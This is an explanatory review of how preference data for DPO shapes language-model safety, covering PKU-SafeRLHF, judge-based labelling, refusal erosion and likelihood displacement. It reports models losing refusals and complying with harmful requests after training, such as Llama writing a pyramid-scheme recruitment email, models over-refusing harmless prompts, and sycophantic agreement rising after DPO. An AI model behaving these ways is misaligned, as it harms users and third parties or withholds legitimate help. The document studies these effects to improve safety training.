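*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) ranks answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The dataset contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with answers from models in the Llama family. Each answer also has a safety label, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. A developer can therefore train on either ranking and know which pairs contain one safe and one unsafe answer.

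The safety label describes the answer, not the request. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that a conversation can count as safe even if the prompt is harmful, provided the answer doesn't enable the harm. Indirect help also counts as unsafe. The hardest answers to label are those that give relevant facts in a neutral tone, because they may count as education under one rubric and assistance under another.

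Separate rankings also produce more consistent labels. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, reports that annotators agreed 69.0% of the time when they ranked only helpfulness and 66.5% when they ranked only safety. Agreement fell to 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The share of labels that passed routine quality checks also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%. To give a single preference, each annotator must decide how much harm to accept in exchange for a useful answer, and people differ on this. Even with separate rankings, annotators disagreed on about a third of the comparisons.

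### The same answers under different rankings

PKU-SafeRLHF contains two rankings of the same answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so researchers can change the criterion while keeping the prompts and answers the same. Kim and colleagues did this with a version of the dataset that has about 27,000 training examples. They fine-tuned a 7B Alpaca model on the data, then trained three copies with ordinary DPO (beta 0.1, learning rate 10⁻⁶, three epochs each). One copy learned from the helpfulness ranking, another from the harmlessness ranking, and the third from the helpfulness ranking without the pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe.

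| Training after SFT | Harmless ratio, unsafe XSTest prompts | Over-refusal, safe XSTest prompts | Harmless ratio, dataset's test prompts | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.5% | 0 |
| DPO, ranked by helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% | 37.6% | 10 |
| DPO, ranked by harmlessness | 81.5% | 4% | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| DPO, ranked by helpfulness, unsafe preferred answers removed | 26.5% | 0.4% | 49.8% | 9.1 |

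GPT-5.1 graded the XSTest answers, and trained reward and cost models produced the last two columns. On the helpfulness scale, the SFT model is at 0 and the model trained on the helpfulness ranking is at 10.

The criterion used to rank the preference pairs had a large effect on safety. Of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, the model trained on helpfulness answered 29 harmlessly and the model trained on harmlessness answered 163. The harmlessness model refused only 10 of the 250 safe prompts. Kim and colleagues give no XSTest results for the SFT model, but on the dataset's own test prompts, training on the helpfulness ranking made the model less safe than it was before DPO. GPT-4's grades show the same order, with a harmless ratio of 43.4% after training on helpfulness, 53.0% for the SFT model, 58.7% with the filtered pairs and 83.8% after training on harmlessness.

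Filtering removes every example whose label favours an unsafe answer, yet the harmless ratio on XSTest rose by only 12 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing bad examples is not enough and that training must explicitly penalise unsafe answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filtered data still includes pairs in which a safe answer is labelled as better than an unsafe one, and the loss on those pairs already penalises the unsafe answer.

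The pairs that filtering removes are probably the most informative ones, because only they show whether safety or helpfulness should take priority when the two conflict. For one request for help with a fraud, the harmful answer might be detailed and the safe answer a curt refusal, so annotators rank the harmful one as more helpful. For another, the harmful answer might ramble while the safe one is considerate and clear, so they rank the safe one as more helpful. Filtering deletes the first pair and keeps the second. In every remaining pair with one safe and one harmful answer, the safe answer is also the more helpful one, so the model can fit the data by learning helpfulness alone.

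Kim and colleagues' method, SafeDPO, reverses the first pair, which keeps the conflict in the data and settles it in favour of safety. The harmlessness ranking also puts the safe answer first in every mixed pair. The helpfulness scores fit this explanation. The filtered model scored 9.1 out of 10, so it had learned nearly the same behaviour as the model trained on the unfiltered helpfulness ranking. Filtering also leaves fewer pairs, so three epochs involve fewer updates, which may account for some of the gap.

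"Helpful" in this dataset means more than doing what the user asked. Kim and colleagues discuss a frustrated user who asks how to mistreat a pet without getting caught. Annotators often labelled answers that suggested ways to calm down as both safer and more helpful than answers that explained how to do it. For their own human evaluation, Kim and colleagues told five evaluators to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. Under this definition, 86.8% of the SFT model's answers were helpful, and only 43% were safe. A ranking based on literal compliance might therefore reduce safety even more than the one they used for training.

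Results from another model are further evidence for the effect of the harmlessness ranking. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained Falcon 11B, an open chat model, on 47,077 pairs built from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with the safer answer preferred. After DPO, a safety classifier judged 99.3% of the model's answers to a large set of risky prompts safe, up from 64.4%. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, except that an already very low mathematics score fell from 0.012 to 0.004. The tests included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so they don't measure whether over-refusal also rose.

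### How much depends on the judge

People wrote the rankings in PKU-SafeRLHF with some help from GPT-4, but many newer datasets rely on a language model for all of the scoring. The judge then has to decide whether a request is harmful before it can decide whether a refusal was right. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, separate these decisions. They have Llama 3.3 70B answer fixed questions about the prompt, such as its topic and whether it asks for a specific method, and about each answer, such as whether it refuses. Eight written rules turn the results into one of five verdicts, from best to worst:

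1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

The answer with the better verdict becomes the preferred one. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies to one of the answers, the pair gets no label. This ranking is more informative than "refusal is safe" because it defines when a refusal should lose. One weakness is that when a request on a sensitive topic asks for a method, the rules class any substantive answer that isn't mainly a refusal as harmful compliance, even if it only offers a safe alternative. The advice about asking for leave could be classed this way.

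Lyu and Rahmani then asked the same Llama model to give a verdict directly. For 93 of 443 pairs (21%), its verdict reversed the label that the rules had produced. Neither set of labels is a reliable standard, but the comparison shows how much the method of asking affects the labels even when the model and the answers stay the same.

To measure the effect on refusal, they trained Gemma 4 12B on the 443 pairs under each set of labels, five times per set. Before DPO, the model refused 45.2% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. It refused 40.5% after training with the rule-based labels and 45.6% with the direct verdicts. On toxic prompts, the refusal rate was 86.1% before DPO and close to 85% with either set of labels. Only over-refusal changed, perhaps because most of the pairs contrast helpful compliance with an unjustified refusal, and few contrast a justified refusal with harmful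 compliance.

Lyu and Rahmani found another source of error in an earlier version of their labels, for which the Llama model described each prompt with one of the answers in its input. In 291 of 481 pairs, its description of the prompt changed depending on which answer was included. They then had it describe each prompt once, without an answer, and used that description for both answers. This reversed 65 of the 465 labels they kept and lowered the trained model's over-refusal by a further 3 percentage points.

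Judges can also fail on the requests where labels matter most. In a separate check on 200 prompts, the Llama model gave no usable description of eight. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and the model refused or offered support instead of filling in the form. A builder who discarded such failures would lose over a third of the examples in that group.

### Two recipes for safety pairs

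**LLM-jp-4.** The Japanese open models that Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe are a recent example of scoring helpfulness and safety with separate instructions. For each prompt, the SFT model writes four answers and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scores them. On ordinary prompts, the judge gives 1 to 10 points for qualities such as usefulness, accuracy and depth. On prompts from a dedicated safety dataset, it gives 1 to 5 points:

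| Safety score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Fully safe and highly appropriate |
| 4 | Safe, with minor problems unrelated to safety |
| 3 | Safe but not useful, or with major problems unrelated to safety |
| 2 | Minor or moderate safety violation |
| 1 | Severe safety violation |

The best-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the worst-scoring answer becomes the dispreferred one. Liu and colleagues keep a safety pair only if the best answer scores above 3 and the two scores differ by at least 1. For ordinary prompts, the best answer must score above 6 and the two scores must differ by at least 2.

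The threshold for the best answer avoids the two main problems in Anthropic's harmless data. A harmful answer scores 1 or 2, so it can't be preferred just because the alternative was worse. A confused but harmless answer should score 3 at most, so it can't be preferred either. The required score difference removes prompts on which the model is already consistent, such as those where all four answers score 5. But a one-point difference also allows pairs of two safe answers, such as a 5 and a 4, which teach the model how to decline well rather than whether to decline.

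A third filter may work against the first two. Liu and colleagues discard any pair in which one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, to keep the model from learning that longer answers are better. A 40-token refusal is therefore never paired with a 300-token harmful answer, and mixed pairs remain only if the refusal is fairly long or the harmful answer is fairly short.

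The remaining safety pairs make up only 0.8% of the 8B model's dataset (1,193 of 154,561 pairs) and 0.9% of the 32B model's (1,327 of 144,131). After DPO, the models scored about 3.7 out of 5 on a Japanese safety benchmark judged by GPT-5.4. It is unknown how much these pairs contributed, because Liu and colleagues don't report the score before DPO, and the SFT data already included safety examples that they repeated 16 times.

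For Index SLM, their 2024 chat model, Li and colleagues used refusals written by the SFT model itself, rather than controlling how a judge scored refusals. They did this because human-written refusals were too improbable under the SFT model and made it refuse too often.

Their example suggests another possible cause of the extra refusals. When the request is to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologises, says that it can't answer the question for now and invites the user to ask something else. It doesn't mention viruses and would fit any request. The model's own refusal explains that viruses damage systems and are illegal to spread, and suggests installing antivirus software and backing up data. Raising the probability of a generic apology could easily make it more likely after harmless prompts too, while a refusal about viruses is much less likely to appear after a question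 about cooking. Separating the two explanations would require human-written refusals as specific as the model's own.

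## How general helpfulness data wears refusal away

DPO on a general dataset can remove refusals that a model learned in SFT, even though most of the pairs concern harmless requests, such as writing a cover letter or explaining a spreadsheet formula. In experiments on small models, a single DPO stage on such data removed more than a quarter of these refusals. Larger models seem to lose fewer, and to lose them mostly on adversarially worded requests.

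### Measuring the loss

Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion. For each benchmark, they subtract one refusal rate from another:

refusal erosion = refusal rate before the training stage − refusal rate after it

The result is in percentage points, and a negative number means that the model refuses more than it did before.

A model can have a low final refusal rate even if DPO reduced it only slightly. Suppose one model refuses 60% of harmful prompts after SFT and 55% after DPO, while another goes from 95% to 70%. The first model ends up less safe, but DPO lowered its refusal rate by only 5 points, so its developer should probably look for the problem in the SFT data. The second model's rate fell by 25 points, so its DPO stage needs attention even though its final rate is higher.

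The drop in refusal also depends on the starting rate, because a model that refuses 10% of harmful prompts can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Comparisons between models are most informative when the models refuse about equally often before the stage begins.

### The same DPO on nearly identical models

To get such models, Lu and colleagues made six copies of an early pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text. They used web pages filtered in different ways for two copies, and mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, prose about how AI systems should behave, and safety text for the other four. The safety text describes harmful scenarios and includes unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions of them.

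All six branches then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lu and colleagues ran the whole procedure with three random seeds. They also applied SFT and DPO to the original checkpoint without the extra 500 million tokens.

After SFT, the branch with ordinary web text refused 89.5% of harmful prompts on average and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO then reduced refusal by the following numbers of percentage points:

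| Last pretraining text | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

The web branch ended at about 57% and the safety branch at about 64%. Even the safety branch lost more than a quarter of its refusals. Losses were largest on XSTest, perhaps because its unsafe prompts closely resemble safe ones, so a small change in the model can make it comply instead of refuse.

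The safety text had an unfair advantage on BeaverTails because 196 of the benchmark's 1,000 prompts also appeared in the safety text's sources. The table leaves out all overlapping prompts.

### What the last pretraining text changed

DPO lowered benchmark scores less when the safety text came later in training. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. With the safety text last, DPO lowered scores by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. With the safety text first, the drops were 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, about as large as without the safety text.

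The safety branch was also trained on its 219 million unique tokens more than twice to reach the 500 million total, so repetition might have caused the loss of refusal. But a version trained on them only once lost nearly the same amount.

It is less clear which feature of the text gives the protection. The prose about AI behaviour contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the model probably wasn't just memorising how refusals sound. Mathematical text didn't help either. But the educational text, which wasn't about safety, helped considerably on XSTest. After DPO, that branch's average refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's. Training on text about harm may therefore not be the only way to protect refusal, although with only three seeds per branch, the test could easily miss a real difference.

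The advantage of safety text over web text held up when Lu and colleagues changed the recipe:

- **Learning rate.** Lowering it to 2 × 10⁻⁷ reduced erosion in both branches, and the gap remained.
- **Preference data.** With about 20,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, the web branch lost 9.1 points and the safety branch 6.8. That run made about 160 updates, compared with 469 on UltraFeedback.
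- **Model.** Pythia-1B, from a different model family, lost 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. Its safety branch refused less than its web branch after SFT (79.6% against 84.3%) and more after DPO (69.1% against 59.0%).

The protection faded when the extra text was a smaller share of pretraining. In the main experiment, the 500 million tokens of safety text followed 49 billion others and made up about 1% of the total. With the overlapping prompts included, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal. When Lu and colleagues added it after 504 billion tokens, it preserved 3.0 points, but results varied so much between seeds that the true effect could be zero. After four trillion tokens, it preserved about half a point. Protection also faded when they shortened the text at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. It was still clear with 50 million tokens but almost absent with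 five million.

The four-trillion-token model also kept more of its refusals, whatever text it was trained on last. After DPO, its web branch still refused 85% of harmful prompts on average, so it can't have lost more than 15 points, less than half the loss in the main experiment. The largest losses therefore come from the main experiment's model, which was trained on very little text by current standards. That model scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

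### How much of the erosion is a loss of safety

DPO can change the wording of refusals without making them less frequent, in which case phrase matching would overstate erosion. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a study of the models LLaDA and Dream, gives an extreme example of how much the measurement method can matter. For the same LLaDA answers to unsafe prompts, it reports a refusal rate of 53.5% using stock openings and 97.5% using WildGuard.

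Such a large error is unlikely in Lu and colleagues' experiment, where phrase matching and WildGuard agreed on at least 97% of answers. If the two methods disagree on at most 3% of answers before DPO and 3% after it, their estimates of erosion can differ by at most 6 points. That is small compared with the web branch's average loss of 32 points, but it matters for the smaller gaps between branches. On AdvBench, the safety branch's advantage was 3.1 points by phrase matching and only 1.4 by WildGuard.

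Some of the refusals that DPO removed were unwanted. The safety branch's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web branch's on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, and 11.3 points less on toxic prompts. The safety text had preserved a general tendency to refuse, including over-refusal, and hadn't made the model better at recognising harm. In the Pythia experiment, however, both branches refused about 38% of the hard harmless prompts after DPO, so the protection doesn't always bring extra over-refusal.

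The two branches differed at most weakly in how often WildGuard classified their answers as harmful, possibly because a model this weak often fails to give useful harmful help even when it complies. Losing the same number of refusals could be considerably more dangerous in a more capable model. The safety branch also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four general benchmarks, a gap that existed before DPO.

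### Why refusals disappear

UltraFeedback's scoring criteria reward following instructions and don't mention harm, so its pairs may teach the model that answering is better than declining. Chatbot Arena voters may also prefer an answer to a refusal. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had five language models score the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts on the same criteria, then trained one model on each set of scores. The five trained models' safety scores ranged from 61.6 to 62.8. This may mean that the criteria matter more than the choice of judge, but the scores could also be this close because the labels had little effect on refusal.

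Lu and colleagues also found that refusal fell in training without any preference pairs. Starting from the same SFT models, they used GRPO to teach the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 59% in both branches, while refusal of harmful prompts fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Training on a second task, combining several numbers to reach a target, lowered refusal by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch.

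No one had ranked answers to harmful requests in these runs, so a learned preference for complying with such requests can't be the whole cause of erosion. The models might still have learned a more general preference for answering. Declining an arithmetic problem earns no reward, so if the SFT models sometimes declined, training would have taught them to attempt an answer, and they might have carried this habit over to other requests. DPO on UltraFeedback reduced refusal in the web branch about twice as much as arithmetic training did, but the two kinds of training differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much the preferences added.

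Another possibility is drift, in which any further training damages refusals unless it includes practice at refusing. The updates change parameters that the model also uses to recognise and decline harmful requests. Penalties for moving away from the SFT model offer little protection, because DPO measures movement only on the answers in its pairs, and in the arithmetic runs it was measured only on answers to arithmetic problems. A model can stay close to the SFT model on all of these answers and still change its behaviour on harmful prompts.

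Refusal fell less at a lower learning rate and in the shorter Chatbot Arena run, which fits this explanation. A check by Lu and colleagues on held-out UltraFeedback pairs fits it too. After DPO, the web and safety branches picked the preferred answer 49.3% and 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. They had lost a large share of their refusals while learning almost nothing that helped them rank new pairs.

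DPO can weaken refusal by different amounts even when it changes models by similar amounts. In a comparison with one seed, it changed the parameters of both branches by about 0.17%, relative to their magnitude, and shifted the models' internal responses to harmful prompts by similar amounts. The web branch still lost more refusal, so the effect of an update must depend on how the model represents refusal or on the direction of the change. Lu and colleagues compared the branches along a direction in the network's activations that earlier research had linked to refusal, but found no clear separation.

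DPO can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less probable, which moves probability to answers outside the pair, some of which could be harmful. This may contribute to erosion under DPO, but it can't explain the arithmetic results, because those runs had no preferred answers whose probability could fall. Lu and colleagues measured the size of the changes in log probability on held-out pairs, which doesn't show whether the preferred answers became more or less likely.

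Drift explains the most, because it covers both DPO and arithmetic. Still, the content of the pairs probably affects which behaviours change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar side effect in the 7B Olmo 3 model, whose rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with a user who is wrong) more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. In separate runs, training on pairs that always ranked a large model's answer above a small model's led to more sycophancy than training on pairs ranked by GPT. If drift alone were responsible, the choice of pairs would matter less.

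### Larger models

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, provide evidence at larger scales because their developers published safety scores after each stage. The Tülu 3 models start from Llama 3.1, which Meta had fully pretrained. Higher scores are better:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
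| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

DPO lowered the score of every Tülu 3 model, by between 2.2 and 5.9 points. Among the Olmo models, it lowered the 32B model's score by 3.2 points but slightly raised the scores of the two 7B models. Reinforcement learning also had mixed effects. For Tülu 3, that stage rewarded correct mathematics and precise instruction following, yet it never lowered a score by more than 1.7 points. Lu and colleagues' small models lost far more after training on arithmetic.

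These scores measure more than refusal. The Tülu 3 figure averages six tests, two of which also give credit for answering harmless prompts, so a drop in over-refusal can hide a drop in refusals of harmful prompts.

Nearly all of the 8B model's overall decline during DPO came from three tests with adversarially worded prompts. On one of them, its score fell from 88.3 to 69.7, and the 70B model's fell from 93.7 to 69.0. On a set of 321 harmful requests, the 8B model's score fell from 98.4 to 94.4, and the 70B model's fell by only one point. The 8B model's score on XSTest, which includes safe prompts, rose from 90.4 to 92.4. A developer who tested only plainly worded requests would have missed most of the decline.

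Size is only one possible reason these models lost less than the billion-parameter ones. They also had much more pretraining, and their developers included safety prompts in the DPO data.

### Mixing safety pairs into general data

If refusals fade because general training data contains no examples of refusing, adding safety pairs to the DPO data should help, as long as the preferred answer in each pair is the safer one.

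Around 15% of the prompts that Lambert and colleagues list for DPO come from safety datasets. For most of their data, GPT-4o rated four answers per prompt on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The best-rated answer became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer the dispreferred one. The criteria didn't include harmlessness, so, as with UltraFeedback, some of the safety prompts could have produced pairs that rewarded compliance.

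*Olmo 3* describes some preference pairs built without a judge. In the DPO data for the Think models, and in roughly half of the data for the Instruct models, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. A safety prompt in these pairs teaches refusal only if the larger model refuses and the smaller one complies, and the pair rewards compliance if only the smaller one refuses. Safety prompts make up about 10% of the Instruct data (26,671 of 259,922) and 6% of the Think data (11,881 of 200,000).

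Adding prompts from a domain doesn't reliably improve a model in that domain. When the Olmo team increased the share of coding prompts in the DPO data, scores on coding benchmarks fell. They attribute such results to a mismatch between the topic of the prompts and how the preferred and rejected answers differ. The same could happen with safety prompts.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a general preference dataset that includes safety pairs. In these pairs, the preferred answer is the SFT model's own refusal, and the dispreferred answer is the same model's ordinary response. When that response complies, the pair trains the model away from behaviour the developer wants to change. The dataset also covers writing and instruction following, so the model learns to refuse alongside other skills.

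The Olmo team also tested pairs from individual domains when choosing their DPO mix, but the scores after each training stage come from the full mixes, so they don't isolate the contribution of the safety pairs. The Olmo results are compatible with safety pairs protecting refusal, but the Tülu 3 models lost refusals despite a larger share of safety prompts. In a direct comparison for SFT, Lambert and colleagues found that removing the safety datasets lowered the 8B model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills about the same. When they instead removed 100,000 real conversations between users and GPT-4, the safety score rose to 95.2, but the model's score on a chat benchmark fell from 12.4 to 7.5.

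## Why training on refusals can reduce refusal

Adding safety pairs to the training data can also reduce refusal. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models on harmful requests alone, marking the refusal as better whenever one answer refused and the other complied. Both models refused less often after training. Most of the pairs contrasted one refusal with another, and DPO can separate two similar answers by making both less probable.

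### How a preferred answer can lose probability

Because the loss depends only on the margin, the phishing example can reach the same loss of 0.127 when both answers become less probable:

| | Before | Refusal gains | Refusal loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the refusal | −20 | −18 | −22 |
| Log probability of the email | −25 | −43 | −47 |
| Reward margin (beta 0.1) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
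| Loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

In the last column, the refusal is about one-seventh as probable as it was before training. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so other answers must have gained the probability that the two answers in the pair lost. The DPO loss doesn't depend on which other answers gained it.

The probability of this one refusal fell by less than 2 in a billion, which no user would notice. But the same parameters also produce the model's other refusals, and if those refusals become less probable too, the refusal rate falls.

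Razin and colleagues call the effect likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in both the loss and the average log probability of the preferred answers during training. The definition also applies to a single preference pair. Displacement is harmless if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, such as a reworded refusal, but catastrophic if they are much worse, such as a working phishing email.

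### A picture with three words

To choose the next token, a model turns the prompt and the response so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its token vector. The model scores each token by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, a calculation called the dot product. A higher score means a higher probability.

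Suppose a model has a three-word vocabulary and represents each word with two numbers (real models use thousands). The vectors are No = (−1, 1), Never = (−1.2, 1) and Yes = (1, 1). The first number separates negative words from positive ones, and Never is slightly more negative than No.

Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden state in the direction that most widens the gap between their scores. That direction is No's vector minus Never's:

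(−1, 1) − (−1.2, 1) = (0.2, 0)

A step of this size changes No's score by −0.2, Never's by −0.24 and Yes's by +0.2. No's lead over Never grows by 0.04, as the loss requires, but Yes gains 0.4 on No. Starting from a hidden state of (−1, 1), repeated steps have this effect:

| Steps | Hidden state | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 42.4% | 51.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
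| 10 | (1, 1) | 10.9% | 8.9% | 80.2% |

After ten steps, the model ranks No above Never, but it answers Yes 80% of the time. Subtracting the vector for Never from the vector for No removed most of what the two words have in common and left a small difference in strength. Because Never is the stronger word, that difference points towards Yes. If the labels were reversed, the hidden state would move the other way and Yes would become less likely.

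The picture leaves out how training changes the token vectors. Training also moves No's vector towards the hidden state, which raises No's score. With vectors as short as these, this effect would be larger than that of the hidden state's movement, so No would become more probable. Displacement occurs only when the hidden state's movement has the larger effect.

Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state is frozen and only the token vectors change, a preferred one-token answer never loses probability. This weakens an earlier explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who studied the same frozen case. They found that pushing down the dispreferred answer shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely, and suggested that this shift causes displacement. In that case, however, the upward push on the preferred answer always offsets the shift.

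### The condition for one-token answers

The general result for one pair of one-token answers gives the speed at which the preferred answer's log probability changes during training:

rate of change of log π(y⁺ | x) = c × [m − a × (W⁺ · W⁻) − S]

The symbols have these meanings:

- W⁺ and W⁻ are the vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, and the raised dot stands for the dot product.
- c is beta × σ(−margin), the factor from the DPO gradient, which is always positive.
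- a is 1 − π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x), which lies between 0 and 2.
- S is the sum of π(z | x) × [W(z) · (W⁺ − W⁻)] over every other token z, where W(z) is that token's vector.
- m is [1 − π(y⁺ | x)] × ‖W⁺‖² + π(y⁻ | x) × ‖W⁻‖² + a × ‖h‖², where h is the hidden state and ‖h‖² is the sum of its squared numbers. It is never negative.

The preferred answer loses probability when a × (W⁺ · W⁻) + S exceeds m. The first term is large when the two tokens' vectors, W⁺ and W⁻, are similar. S is large when the tokens to which the model already assigns high probability have vectors that point in the direction W⁺ − W⁻.

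A companion theorem shows that, among tokens outside the pair, those with the largest value of W(z) · (W⁺ − W⁻) gain most. In the three-word picture, this value is 0.2 for Yes. In the real models that Razin and colleagues examined, the part of W⁺ − W⁻ at right angles to W⁺ was larger than the part along it. Most of the movement therefore has little to do with the preferred token's meaning, so tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings can gain.

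The theorems assume very small training steps and treat the hidden state as if training could set it directly, although it depends on all the network's parameters. They describe the change at one moment in training, not the result of a full run.

### Experiments with a single prompt

*LeanPO* (2025), a paper on models that process video, lists three causes that researchers have proposed for displacement: too little model capacity, conflicting signals from different examples, and a poor starting point after SFT. To test whether displacement requires any of these, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The prompts asked whether the model would make a certain statement. Each run lasted 100 training steps. They repeated the experiment with up to ten prompts per pair of words and excluded runs in which the loss ever rose.

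| Model | Preferred over | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Gains by words of a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

An eight-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to learn one word, so neither of the first two causes is necessary for displacement. The preferred token also lost probability in base models without SFT, but in those models words with a different meaning gained probability less often. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis in which DPO depends strongly on its SFT starting point. In the runs above, the starting point seems to have affected where the probability went more than whether displacement occurred.

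Each fall in the table is the largest drop between any two points in a run, so it can overstate the change over the whole run. Gemma's No and Llama's Sure both recovered from their drops, and by the last step No was on average 0.84 more probable than at the start and Sure was 0.86 more probable.

OLMo's "No" lost nearly all its probability, but the tokens that gained changed during training. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the biggest gainers in all eight usable runs. By step 25, "Yes" had dropped out of the top three in every run, and most of the gain had gone to a lower-case "no" with a space before it. The displacement had changed from catastrophic to harmless, so a developer who stopped training early would have seen the worse result.

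### Scoring the similarity of longer answers

For answers of many tokens, the hidden state changes with every token, and its similarity across the two answers also matters. Razin and colleagues turn this into a number for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = (H⁺ · H⁻) − (H⁺ · H⁺)

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred answer. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement.

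In the full theorem, each dot product between two hidden states has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. The score simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one. This is a rough approximation, since an average of just over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested.

Length also affects the score. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred answer usually raises the score. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma contrasts a 268-token tutorial on braiding hair with a 564-token one, while one of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama contrasts a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token non-answer.

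This would be a problem for safety data, because a short refusal paired with a long harmful answer could get a high score even though the two are very different. For safety pairs, Razin and colleagues therefore replace each sum with an average over the answer's tokens. Suppose the average hidden state is (2, 1) for the preferred refusal, (1.9, 1.1) for a second refusal and (−1, 2) for a harmful answer. The two refusals score 4.9 − 5 = −0.1, while the preferred refusal and the harmful answer score 0 − 5 = −5.

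They tested the original score on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For each of three models, they picked five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model, as predicted, preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Two simpler measures didn't predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the similarity of the final hidden states alone. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

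*Suan* (2026) describes displacement as a structural artefact of the gradients in DPO and related losses. The phishing example shows that the loss permits displacement, but training on the low-scoring groups with the same loss made their preferred answers more probable. Much of the outcome therefore depends on which pairs are chosen.

### Training on the model's own refusals

Razin and colleagues built the preference data for their safety experiment using the standard on-policy method. Each chat model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in an early version of SORRY-Bench, and the benchmark's judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the labels differed, they marked the refusal as preferred. If the labels matched, they used PairRM, a small reward model, to choose the preferred answer.

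The two models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. One pass through the training pairs, with beta at 0.1, had these effects:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Average change in log probability of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |

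The refusal rates are for the training prompts, and refusal on held-out prompts fell by a similar amount. Each run had about 370 pairs and used 32 per update, so it made only about a dozen updates.

In one training example, a user asks for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama writes the email after DPO, although its two original answers each consisted of a one-sentence refusal and an identically worded offer to help with something else.

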